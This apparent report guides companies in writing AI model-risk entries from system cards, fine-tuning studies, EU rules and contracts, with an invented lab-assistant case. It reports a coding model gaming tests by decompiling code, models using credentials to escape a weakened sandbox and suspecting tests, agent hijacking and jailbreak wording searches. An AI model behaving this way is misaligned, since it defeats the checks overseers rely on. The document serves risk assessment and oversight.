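Further training on harmless examples doesn't reliably repair the damage either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on a set of face images and then described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene. An automated judge gave that answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This is only one picture, but it shows that a partial recovery can leave bad behaviour in place.

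None of these studies gives a rate that the insurer could apply to its own model, since the damage can vary with the model, the data and the training settings. The insurer can measure the change itself by sending the same harmful requests to the original and the fine-tuned model. The requests don't have to be about weapons such as nerve agents. If the original refuses 190 of 200 requests for help with fraud and phishing, but the fine-tuned model refuses only 150, the insurer should stop citing the provider's refusal results on any subject. If both models refuse 190, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning hasn't reduced refusals about weapons either. The insurer should tell the provider before running such a test on a hosted model, or it may lose its account.

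### What a company loses with downloaded weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers does not have the provider's classifiers, monitoring or account suspensions. It also does not receive fixes that the provider makes to its hosted service after release, such as a block for a newly discovered jailbreak.

A company that runs downloaded weights can replace the provider's safeguards with its own. It can add a separate filter, keep logs and close the accounts of staff who misuse the assistant. But the provider's tests of its own filters aren't evidence that the company's filters work. If a system card reports that outside testers failed to break the hosted service, the company can't cite that result. It can cite a test of the model's built-in refusals if it hasn't fine-tuned the model.

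Some of the premises from the previous section are easier to defend when the company runs an open-weight model itself. The weights stay the same until the company replaces them, so an alias can't switch to a new version without the company's knowledge, and requests go to an older model only if the company sets one up. The company can also test the model as harshly as it likes without a provider blocking it.

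The insurer can still argue that its claims assistant adds little to the risk of weapons misuse, because anybody can download an open model and remove its protections. This argument doesn't apply to the risk of unauthorised action, because an agent that can approve payments is just as dangerous to the insurer whether or not strangers can download the same model.

### What 500 model cards contain

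Many open models don't have a system card like the ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, only a model card, which is often just the text on the download page. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They searched the cards for safety-related keywords, based on a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST, and recorded each model's licence and any acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses).

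Nearly all the models (498) had a card of some kind, and 425 had an explicit licence. The study found safety-specific fields for 376 models but an acceptable use policy for only 106.

They also report that 256 cards mention CBRN "information or capabilities" and that 288 fall in the information security category. The number of cards that discuss weapons or hacking must be lower, possibly much lower, because the keywords are too broad. The CBRN keywords include any word that begins with "capabilit" or "danger", so a card that advertises a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count. The information security keywords include "capabilities" and "availability". A keyword match also doesn't show that anyone tested the model.

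The amount of documentation depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so an insurer can't assume that a widely used model is well documented.

Chae and colleagues complain that the cards' safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without details of what the developer tested or when the protections failed. They also complain that cards rarely explain how other models influenced the one on offer. Developers often train a model on text from another company's model, or use another model to grade its answers. If a card omits this, a reader can't tell where the model's refusals came from or which other developer's findings might be relevant.

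About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which place almost no limits on what people may do with the model. Qwen has a usage policy, but its model cards don't refer to it, and most of its models carry the Apache licence. The researchers argue that a licence like this often overrides the policy. Even where a ban is enforceable, the developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model. So a use policy that bans weapons work shows the insurer what the developer wants, but does little to prevent that work.

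They propose three linked documents to fix this. A "safety card" would record where a model came from, how the developer trained it to refuse, and how it behaved under realistic misuse. A standard use policy would list the forbidden uses, and a revised Apache licence would attach the policy as an exhibit, which should make the policy easier to enforce.

The template's notice about modified models is the most useful part for the insurer. It states that the safety findings apply "only to this specific release" and recommends that anyone who fine-tunes the model repeat at least the key safety tests. An insurer could adopt that rule without waiting for developers to use the template.

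Under the proposal, developers would still describe their own models, and they have an incentive to be selective. Chae and colleagues accept this, but argue that inconsistencies between a card, a policy and a licence would be easier to spot, and that auditors and hosting platforms could check the claims. Nobody has yet shown that the three documents together reduce misuse. The template has tick-boxes for medical advice, self-harm and requests for malicious code, but no section on CBRN weapons, so a developer could complete every field without answering the bank's question.

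### Government tests of open models

When a developer publishes little, a government test may be the best evidence available. In September 2025, CAISI, the US testing body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The DeepSeek models were also less capable, with some of the largest gaps on cyber tasks.

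A company that used R1-0528 could have recorded that the model was less capable at hacking than the leading American models of the time and much less resistant to misuse. These two findings need separate grades because they call for different controls. The hijacking result is the most relevant to a claims assistant, which reads documents from strangers.

These figures are more than a year old, so they are poor evidence about any newer model from DeepSeek, let alone one from another Chinese company. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI to win customers abroad. The insurer can still use the measurements, but it should record who made them. The headline results also don't cover the models' knowledge of biological or radiological weapons. If an insurer finds no test of the exact model it has downloaded, it should write "no outside evaluation found" and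 give the date of its search.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission treats a company as a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

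The insurer is far below this threshold. If each of its ten thousand claims is 3,000 tokens long and it trains on them three times, it uses 90 million tokens. That is about 0.0006% of the original training data, assuming the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The insurer would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

If the original developer doesn't disclose how much computation it used and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The second threshold is a hundredth of the first, so whether a modification exceeds the threshold could depend on how the original model is classified.

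The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given modification takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. It also reasons that, with this much extra training, the original provider could no longer foresee how the systemic risk would change. This reasoning seems right for capabilities, but the fine-tuning experiments show that refusals can weaken after very little training, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether safeguards still work. An insurer whose fine-tuning falls far below the threshold probably doesn't have a provider's duties, but it can't infer from this how its model will behave.

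It also isn't entirely clear how firm the threshold is. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion", which leaves room to argue that a small modification changed the risk significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite and says modifiers become providers specifically when they pass one third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

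For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own modification, including the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider then has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

### The case of Composer 2

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to pass the threshold, but one apparently did eight months later. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched the coding model Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, and presented it as its own. Users then found references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had started from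 Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor's added training used about three times as much computation as the original training, or nine times the Commission's threshold. In the newsletter *Model Drop*, handyai (2026) puts Cursor's share for the next version, Composer 2.5, at 85%, which would make the added training nearly six times the original.

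The conclusion that Cursor became a provider under the guidelines depends on several assumptions:

1. **Robinson's figure measures the right thing.** The Commission doesn't count evaluations or failed experiments whose results the developer threw away. But Cursor could leave out seven eighths of its added computation and still exceed one third, so the rough figure is good enough.
2. **Cursor made the modification itself.** The guidelines suggest looking at who controlled the weights. Moonshot said the arrangement ran through another company, Fireworks AI, whose exact role could matter.
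3. **Cursor supplies the model in the EU.** Composer 2 doesn't need to be available as a download or over an API, since the guidelines also cover models inside an app.
4. **Composer 2 is still a general-purpose model.** The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, such as transcribing speech. Cursor could argue that its model only writes code, but a model built on Kimi K2.5 has probably kept many other abilities.

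Composer 2 might count as a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission includes the operations used to train any existing weights that a developer starts from. Composer 2's total is about four times that of Kimi K2.5, so it would exceed that threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A common estimate of training operations multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about Composer 2.5, reports that Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. With that number, Kimi K2.5 would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations after about 13 trillion tokens. This is quite plausible, since the Commission's examples include far smaller models trained on 18 and 36 trillion tokens. The estimate is rough, though, because the Commission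 gives the formula for models that use all their parameters at once.

A company that uses Composer 2 would therefore struggle to complete a risk file, though none of this shows that Cursor has broken the law. Before the disclosure, the company couldn't have known that a document about Kimi K2.5 was relevant. Afterwards, it could cite whatever Moonshot had published about Kimi K2.5, but most of the computation used to make Composer 2 came after that model.

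Most public information about Cursor's own training concerns performance. Cursor published a paper on how it trained Composer 2, but it hasn't disclosed the additional training data for Composer 2.5 or which model wrote the synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. handyai reports that Composer 2.5 launched without a system card.

Cursor disclosed one finding that belongs in a risk file. During training, Composer 2.5 sometimes found clever ways to pass a test without doing the task properly, for example by decompiling existing Java code to recover what it was supposed to write. handyai describes several such cases. These cases are evidence of unauthorised shortcuts by a coding agent, and a system card for Kimi K2.5 couldn't have reported them because they arose during Cursor's training.

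### When one model can stand in for another

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a signatory rely on an earlier risk assessment, instead of repeating all of it, when a model is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and was reported to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well enough and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

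The new model then has to meet three conditions. The table applies them to Composer 2, with Kimi K2.5 as the reference, and to the insurer's fine-tuned claims model. The Code doesn't apply to the insurer, but its conditions make a good checklist.

| Condition | Composer 2 and cyber risk | The insurer's claims model |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different way for the risk to arise | Doubtful if the new model works for longer, or with more access, as a coding agent | Likely to hold for weapons, but not if the insurer adds new tools |
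| No higher scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases | Hard to meet, because Cursor trained the model to be better at coding | Likely to hold, but the insurer has to run some tests to know |
| No known difference, including in safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk | Unclear without a comparison of refusals | Unclear until the insurer compares refusals before and after |

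Cursor would first have to show that Kimi K2.5 qualifies as a reference. Kimi K2.5 came out after July 2025, so to qualify it would need the full assessment and the report to the AI Office. Having the weights helps Cursor understand the model, but the Code calls for all the information needed for a full assessment, which the weights alone don't provide.

Cursor would probably find the second condition hardest to meet for cyber risk. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 47.9 for Cursor's previous model. The test doesn't measure hacking, and the fair comparison would be with Kimi K2.5 itself. But a provider that advertises large gains in coding can't easily claim that none of them help with cyberattacks. The same claim is easier to make about biological weapons, since training on code is unlikely to teach a model much about pathogens.

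The rule seems to suit a large developer that releases a smaller version of its own model better than a company that builds on another developer's, because the Code assumes a developer knows its own models well enough. The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties under the Act, according to their statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. The Code also recognises the importance of cooperation between providers and the companies that modify their models, including agreements to share information about risk. A modifier that wants to rely on the original provider's assessment should ask for such an agreement before it starts training.

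A provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its report for a "similarly safe or safer" model, or have outside evaluators test it. If the insurer finds neither a summary nor an outside evaluation for a model it uses, this exemption may be why. The insurer can ask which reference model the provider chose and read that model's system card too. If that model later stops qualifying as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, so the insurer should ask again at its next review.

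## Writing the risk entry, and how much reliance is reasonable

The insurer's claims assistant is an easy case for weapons risk, since few people would look for help with a pathogen in a motor-claims tool. A research assistant for laboratories is a harder case. Tarnfield, an invented company with invented users, tests and results, sells one to university and biotech laboratories, where about 1,100 scientists log in to it. The assistant searches published papers and a library of laboratory protocols, and writes and runs code to analyse data. Tarnfield reaches Anthropic's model over the API and hasn't fine-tuned it.

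### Which model the entry describes

Tarnfield's engineers first wanted to use Claude Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that the model's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and that Claude Opus 5 answers those requests instead. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests. If an assistant sold as running on Fable 5.2 used the same fallbacks, an older model would answer many of its central questions. Its model-risk file would then need the system cards for all three models.

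Tarnfield therefore calls Opus 5 directly and leaves fallback off, so that one card covers every answer. The drawback is that Anthropic gives Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8, which block less biology content than Fable's do. Tarnfield should record its reason, because a customer could fairly ask why it chose the less restricted model.

### The CBRN entry

| Line | CBRN entry, November 30, 2026 |
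|---|---|
| Claim | The model may be able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Tarnfield relies on the provider's safeguards and its own access controls to prevent this. |
| Source and version | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, July 24, 2026 (saved copy). The model name in the API log matches. |
| What the source tested | Chemical and biological ability, using the highest score from several versions, one of them without safety training. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. These thresholds don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons. |
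| What differs in the product | Most users have more training than the people in the CB-1 definition. The assistant can search 60,000 protocols and run code. |
| Tarnfield's own evidence | The assistant refused 300 of 300 openly harmful requests. A biosafety adviser reviewed the protocol library, and Tarnfield removed 140 protocols. |
| Remaining uncertainty | Nobody has measured what the model can do with this library. The refusal test doesn't cover skilled attackers. Tarnfield has no evidence on radiological or nuclear help. |
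| Owner | Head of product safety; the chief scientist is deputy |
| Review trigger | A new model, card version, tool, document collection or type of customer; a change in the provider's safeguards; a confirmed case of misuse; otherwise May 31, 2027 |

The claim is deliberately unfavourable. Tarnfield would have to prove a claim of low risk in the rest of the entry, and it can't. The unfavourable claim is also the reason for the controls.

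The line on what differs is the hardest to write because Tarnfield's product may be more dangerous than the model Anthropic tested. The protocol library could supply details the model lacks, and trained users are better at spotting the model's mistakes. Tarnfield therefore can't simply assume the inheritance premise that its harness adds nothing.

Newer models already save trained people a lot of time. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's latest card on an exercise in which participants had 16 hours for a demanding scientific task. Of the 16 people who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of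 10 for feasibility.

These results concern stronger models than Tarnfield's, so they don't belong in the entry as evidence about Opus 5, but they show why a model upgrade has to trigger a review. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have crossed the threshold, as Reed and colleagues asked about earlier cards.

### The cyber entry

The cyber risk entry needs two columns because misuse and unauthorised action require different evidence. The assistant runs code in a closed environment called the sandbox.

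| Line | Misuse by a user | Unauthorised action by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards off, the model can attack weakly defended company networks. The standard safeguards make this harder for users. | The assistant may sometimes exceed its instructions. The sandbox limits what it can reach. |
| Source and version | The Opus 5 card, and AISI's test of an early checkpoint | The Opus 5 card, read with Anthropic's card of September 1, 2026 |
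| What the source tested | Hacking with safeguards off; an attack on an undefended simulated network; outside attempts to defeat the safeguards, the longest about 100 hours | Anthropic's internal use, where fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses involved attempts to get round restrictions |
| What differs in the product | Users can run the code that the model writes | The assistant reads papers by strangers and can open a laboratory's data files |
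| Tarnfield's own evidence | All 25 scripted attempts to reach the internet from the sandbox failed | In 300 ordinary tasks with a forbidden folder in view, the assistant never tried to open the folder |
| Remaining uncertainty | A user can copy code out of the sandbox and run it elsewhere | The model may have recognised the test. Hidden instructions in papers need a separate test. |
| Owner | Head of security | Head of security |
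| Review trigger | As for CBRN, plus any published jailbreak of Opus 5's cyber safeguards | As for CBRN, plus any new permission |

The second column cites a later card because Anthropic's view changed. In July, the Opus 5 card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". On September 1, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the summer's incidents. That card doesn't describe Opus 5, but the reason seems to apply to it too. A file that quoted only the July rating would be accurate but wouldn't reflect this change.

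Anthropic is also less sure about its customers' use than a reader of the ratings might expect. In its August 2026 risk report, it argues that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is less likely in external use than in internal use, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Tarnfield therefore has good reason to put more effort into its own sandbox.

In Anthropic's tests, newer models were less likely to reach outside a weak sandbox. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The article gives no figure for Opus 5, so Tarnfield can't cite one from it. Mythos 5.2's low rate is also harder to interpret because it voiced suspicion that it was being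 tested more often than earlier Claude models did.

An upgrade can also make some behaviour worse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. If Tarnfield moved to Opus 5.5, it would have to repeat its refusal test.

### A sentence that the evidence supports

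Customers often want one sentence instead of a table. Tarnfield's sales team might write the first of these:

- Poor: "The provider has confirmed the model is safe."
- Supportable: "Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and judges that it falls short of its threshold for novel ones (system card, July 24, 2026). We rely on Anthropic's safeguards, which we can't fully test, and we have checked that refusals, logging and access limits work in our product."

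Anthropic published a judgement about two thresholds, which is not the confirmation described in the poor sentence. The less favourable half of that judgement matters most to a laboratory. The word "safe" also appears without a specified risk, so a customer could read it as a promise about weapons, hacking, data leaks or wrong answers.

The supportable sentence is longer because it states its limits, which readers are unlikely to supply themselves. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) let 21 people explore a website that grades AI models on risk. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the same gap would explain how "not CB-2" becomes "safe" after two or three people have summarised it.

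### What the company can test, and what it should leave alone

Tarnfield can test everything it built or configured:

| What to test | How |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Run scripts in the sandbox that try to reach the internet and other customers' files |
| Document filter | Search for the 140 removed protocols, by title and in other words |
| Logging | Pick 20 past sessions and reconstruct who asked, which model answered and what code ran |
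| Refusal handling | Check that a blocked request produces a clear message, not a blank answer or a retry on another model |
| Refusals in its own harness | Send openly harmful requests through the finished product, with its system prompt and document search switched on |

The logging test matches the OCC's framework for bank examiners, which, according to the National Law Review, describes records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions. The table leaves out reports from users. OpenAI advises developers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. Tarnfield could test that too, by sending in a fake report and timing the reply.

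In Tarnfield's refusal test, the requests state a harmful aim but contain no technical detail, and its software cuts off each answer after 40 tokens. Tarnfield can therefore see whether the model starts to comply without receiving usable instructions. It should also get the provider's written agreement before running the test. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to bypass safety mitigations, but OpenAI's developer guidance recommends attacking one's own application, so an OpenAI customer should ask which tests are permitted.

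Tarnfield shouldn't test weapons uplift, because it would have to ask its own biologists to try to plan an attack with the assistant's help. Tarnfield would learn little if they failed, since a better team might have succeeded, and it would have a weapons plan on its servers if they succeeded. The adviser's review of the library is a reasonable substitute, because the adviser looks for documents that could fill gaps in a model's knowledge and nobody has to try to plan an attack.

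### What 300 clean trials show

A test with no failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. Suppose the assistant fails on a share *p* of requests, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*.

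| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Tarnfield's 300 clean trials therefore support "below about 1%". One failure in 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

Even a rate below 1% may not be good enough. If scientists give the assistant 50,000 tasks a month, it could open a forbidden folder up to 500 times a month and still be consistent with the test result. Tarnfield would need about 30,000 clean trials to support a rate below 1 in 10,000, and it is much easier to have the software deny access to the folder.

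The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If staff write 30 requests and send each one ten times, they have 300 results but perhaps only 30 independent ones, and the bound could be closer to 10%. Tarnfield's testers should write 300 different requests and base the ordinary tasks on what its users do.

### Why the rule fails against attackers

The 3/*n* rule gives the failure rate for requests like those in the test. An attacker looks for the requests that are unlike them.

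Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. Tarnfield's 300 trials would have a 97% chance of missing every such wording. An attacker whose software tries 20,000 wordings at random would have about an 86% chance of finding one, and could then reuse it. The safeguards' failure rate against that attacker would then be close to 100%, even though Tarnfield's bound was correct for its own sample. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so they may need far fewer attempts.

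Even small changes in wording affect safety results. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering four risk areas including CBRN and cyber offence. They varied each request in four ways meant to preserve the harm, and also placed it in a simulated workplace conversation. Scoring each model by its worst result on each item, instead of averaging all the results, lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points.

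Part of that drop is automatic, since the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. A human check also found that 17% of the sampled changes hadn't preserved the original harm. On the other hand, an attacker would tailor the wording to break a particular model, and Emmerson and colleagues didn't.

Tarnfield should therefore write "no failures in 300 requests that our staff wrote" and not mention attackers. For evidence about attackers, it has to cite tests by people who tried to break the safeguards, including how many hours they spent and what methods they used.

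### What standard contracts disclaim

A system card isn't a warranty, as the providers' standard terms make clear. Under Anthropic's terms as of late November 2026, the company provides its services "as is" and disclaims fitness for a particular purpose. The customer must evaluate whether the outputs suit its use and whether a person should review them. Liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses.

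The indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's legal costs, are lopsided for this purpose. Anthropic defends customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property. Customers defend Anthropic against claims that arise from their inputs or from use that breaks the usage policy, including use by their own users. If Tarnfield pays $200,000 a year in fees, it could normally recover at most that amount from Anthropic for a failed safeguard. But the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so if a scientist misused the assistant and a victim sued Anthropic, the amount Tarnfield owed Anthropic would be uncapped.

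OpenAI promises slightly more in its May 2025 agreement. It warrants that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation, and otherwise provides them "as is". A customer that wants to use this warranty should check whether "documentation" includes system cards. The agreement has a similar 12-month cap, with exceptions such as gross negligence. A later version, dated January 1, 2026 and archived by ConductAtlas, still excludes indirect damages.

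OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for an agent's actions and require them to set limits and provide oversight suited to the task. An API customer can lose OpenAI's protection against infringement claims if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

### What a negotiated contract can add

Tarnfield's review triggers work only if it hears about changes, and the providers' standard terms promise less notice than they seem to. The main text of Anthropic's terms sets notice periods for new prices, new terms and termination, but none for a change of model or a safety incident. The terms also incorporate other documents, such as service-specific terms, so Tarnfield has to read those as well. OpenAI promises notice when an update "materially reduces" functionality, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. This clause wouldn't require notice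 of an update that made the model better at hacking, because such an update wouldn't reduce functionality.

The National Law Review suggests that banks consider an AI addendum to their vendor contracts. For Tarnfield's entries, these clauses would matter most:

- **Changes.** The provider gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model or loosens a safeguard on Tarnfield's access route, and same-day notice of an emergency change.
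- **Incidents.** The provider reports any incident in which the model acted outside its limits or someone defeated its safeguards, even if Tarnfield's data wasn't involved.
- **Fuller reports.** Tarnfield may read less redacted versions of the provider's risk reports.
- **Testing.** The provider permits the refusal test in writing.

Tarnfield should also negotiate a sentence in the clause on reports that lets it state a report's conclusion and say that it has seen the evidence. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer may share confidential information only with its own employees, agents and advisers, so Tarnfield could read a fuller report and still be unable to show it to the laboratories that asked for it.

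Providers already share some audit reports. Anthropic offers customers SOC 2 Type II reports, and OpenAI supplies its latest security audit once a year on request. These reports cover how the provider protects its systems and data, so they belong in the file under information security. They would be misleading as evidence about a model's weapons or hacking capabilities.

A small company may get none of the extra clauses. Even banks struggle, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), written with three other trade groups, because so few companies supply frontier models and cloud computing that a bank can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere. The 2023 US guidance on third parties advises a bank in this position to document what it couldn't find out, understand the resulting risk and consider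 ways to reduce it. Tarnfield should do the same, although the guidance may change. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include proposed new guidance on third-party risk, dated September 11.

### Three views of reasonable reliance

Tarnfield's entries rely on Anthropic for some things and on its own tests for others. People disagree about where that boundary should be.

One view is that a downstream company should rely on the provider's tests for dangerous capabilities, because the provider has the specialists, the computing power and a version of the model without safety training. Every customer uses the same weights, so if a thousand customers each ran weapons tests, they would mostly repeat one another's work and leave hazardous material in a thousand places. If the provider's tests are poor, a regulator can fix them once for every customer.

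The four trade groups defend part of this view. They want regulators to stop criticising banks for lacking information that vendors don't make commercially available, and not to expect banks to supervise their vendors' suppliers directly. These changes would spare their members a lot of paperwork. But the groups don't recommend blind trust. The Consumer Bankers Association would judge a bank on its monitoring and its "circuit breakers", meaning controls that detect a failure, isolate the system and switch to an alternative. It concedes that real-time monitoring tools are still at an early stage.

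Others would require separate evidence for each deployment. A provider can't know about Tarnfield's protocol library, and a claim about a product needs evidence about that product. Neumann and Singh's argument about cascades supports this view, since components that pass their own tests can still fail together. So do the providers' contracts, which make the customer responsible for judging whether the outputs suit its use. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the lack of definitive guidance doesn't remove a bank's obligation to face the risks.

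A third approach scales the evidence to the product's users, permissions and consequences. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC's framework for examiners works this way, with factors that include whether an action can be reversed and how sensitive the data is. The framework has four illustrative tiers, from tools under full human control to autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or finances. The argument for scaling is that effort is limited, so time spent testing a document summariser is unavailable for testing an agent that can move money.

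The tiers would fit Tarnfield badly, though. Its assistant might be placed in a low tier because a scientist reads every answer and the assistant can't make payments, yet its worst misuse could kill people who are neither customers nor users. A company that scales its evidence by tier should also consider how the product could help someone harm outsiders.

### Where the three views part

On all three views, Tarnfield should test its permissions and logs, and almost no one would have it attempt a weapons plan. The views differ on whether a product can be much more dangerous than the model inside it, and on what to do when nobody knows. On the first view, Tarnfield should launch the assistant and cite the card. On the second, it should wait until it has evidence about the library. On the third, whether to launch depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

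The available evidence mildly favours relying on the provider's capability evaluations, because Anthropic's more persistent harness raised Opus 5's ExploitBench score only slightly. But ExploitBench is a hacking test and the harness was generic, and a library of specialist protocols might improve performance more.

The evidence on behaviour favours separate tests. The drop that Emmerson and colleagues found suggests that an average refusal score for one set of wordings is a poor guide to the worst result in another. The sandbox results are mixed. The escape rate fell from 39% to 3.1% between versions of the provider's model, an improvement no customer could have achieved, but whether an escape does damage depends on what the customer left accessible.

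A provider or government institute could settle much of the argument about capabilities by running its expert exercise twice, once with the model alone and once with a typical protocol library and code tools added. If the results were similar, companies like Tarnfield could cite the card with more confidence. If they differed, the provider could list the kinds of tools for which its finding doesn't hold.

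Until someone does this, it seems reasonable for Tarnfield to rely on Anthropic for what the model knows, and on its own tests for permissions, logging and refusals. The protocol library falls between the two, and the possible harm justifies caution even without proof. Tarnfield has already removed the protocols that worried its adviser. It could also limit the rest to laboratories whose biosafety officer has approved the users by name.
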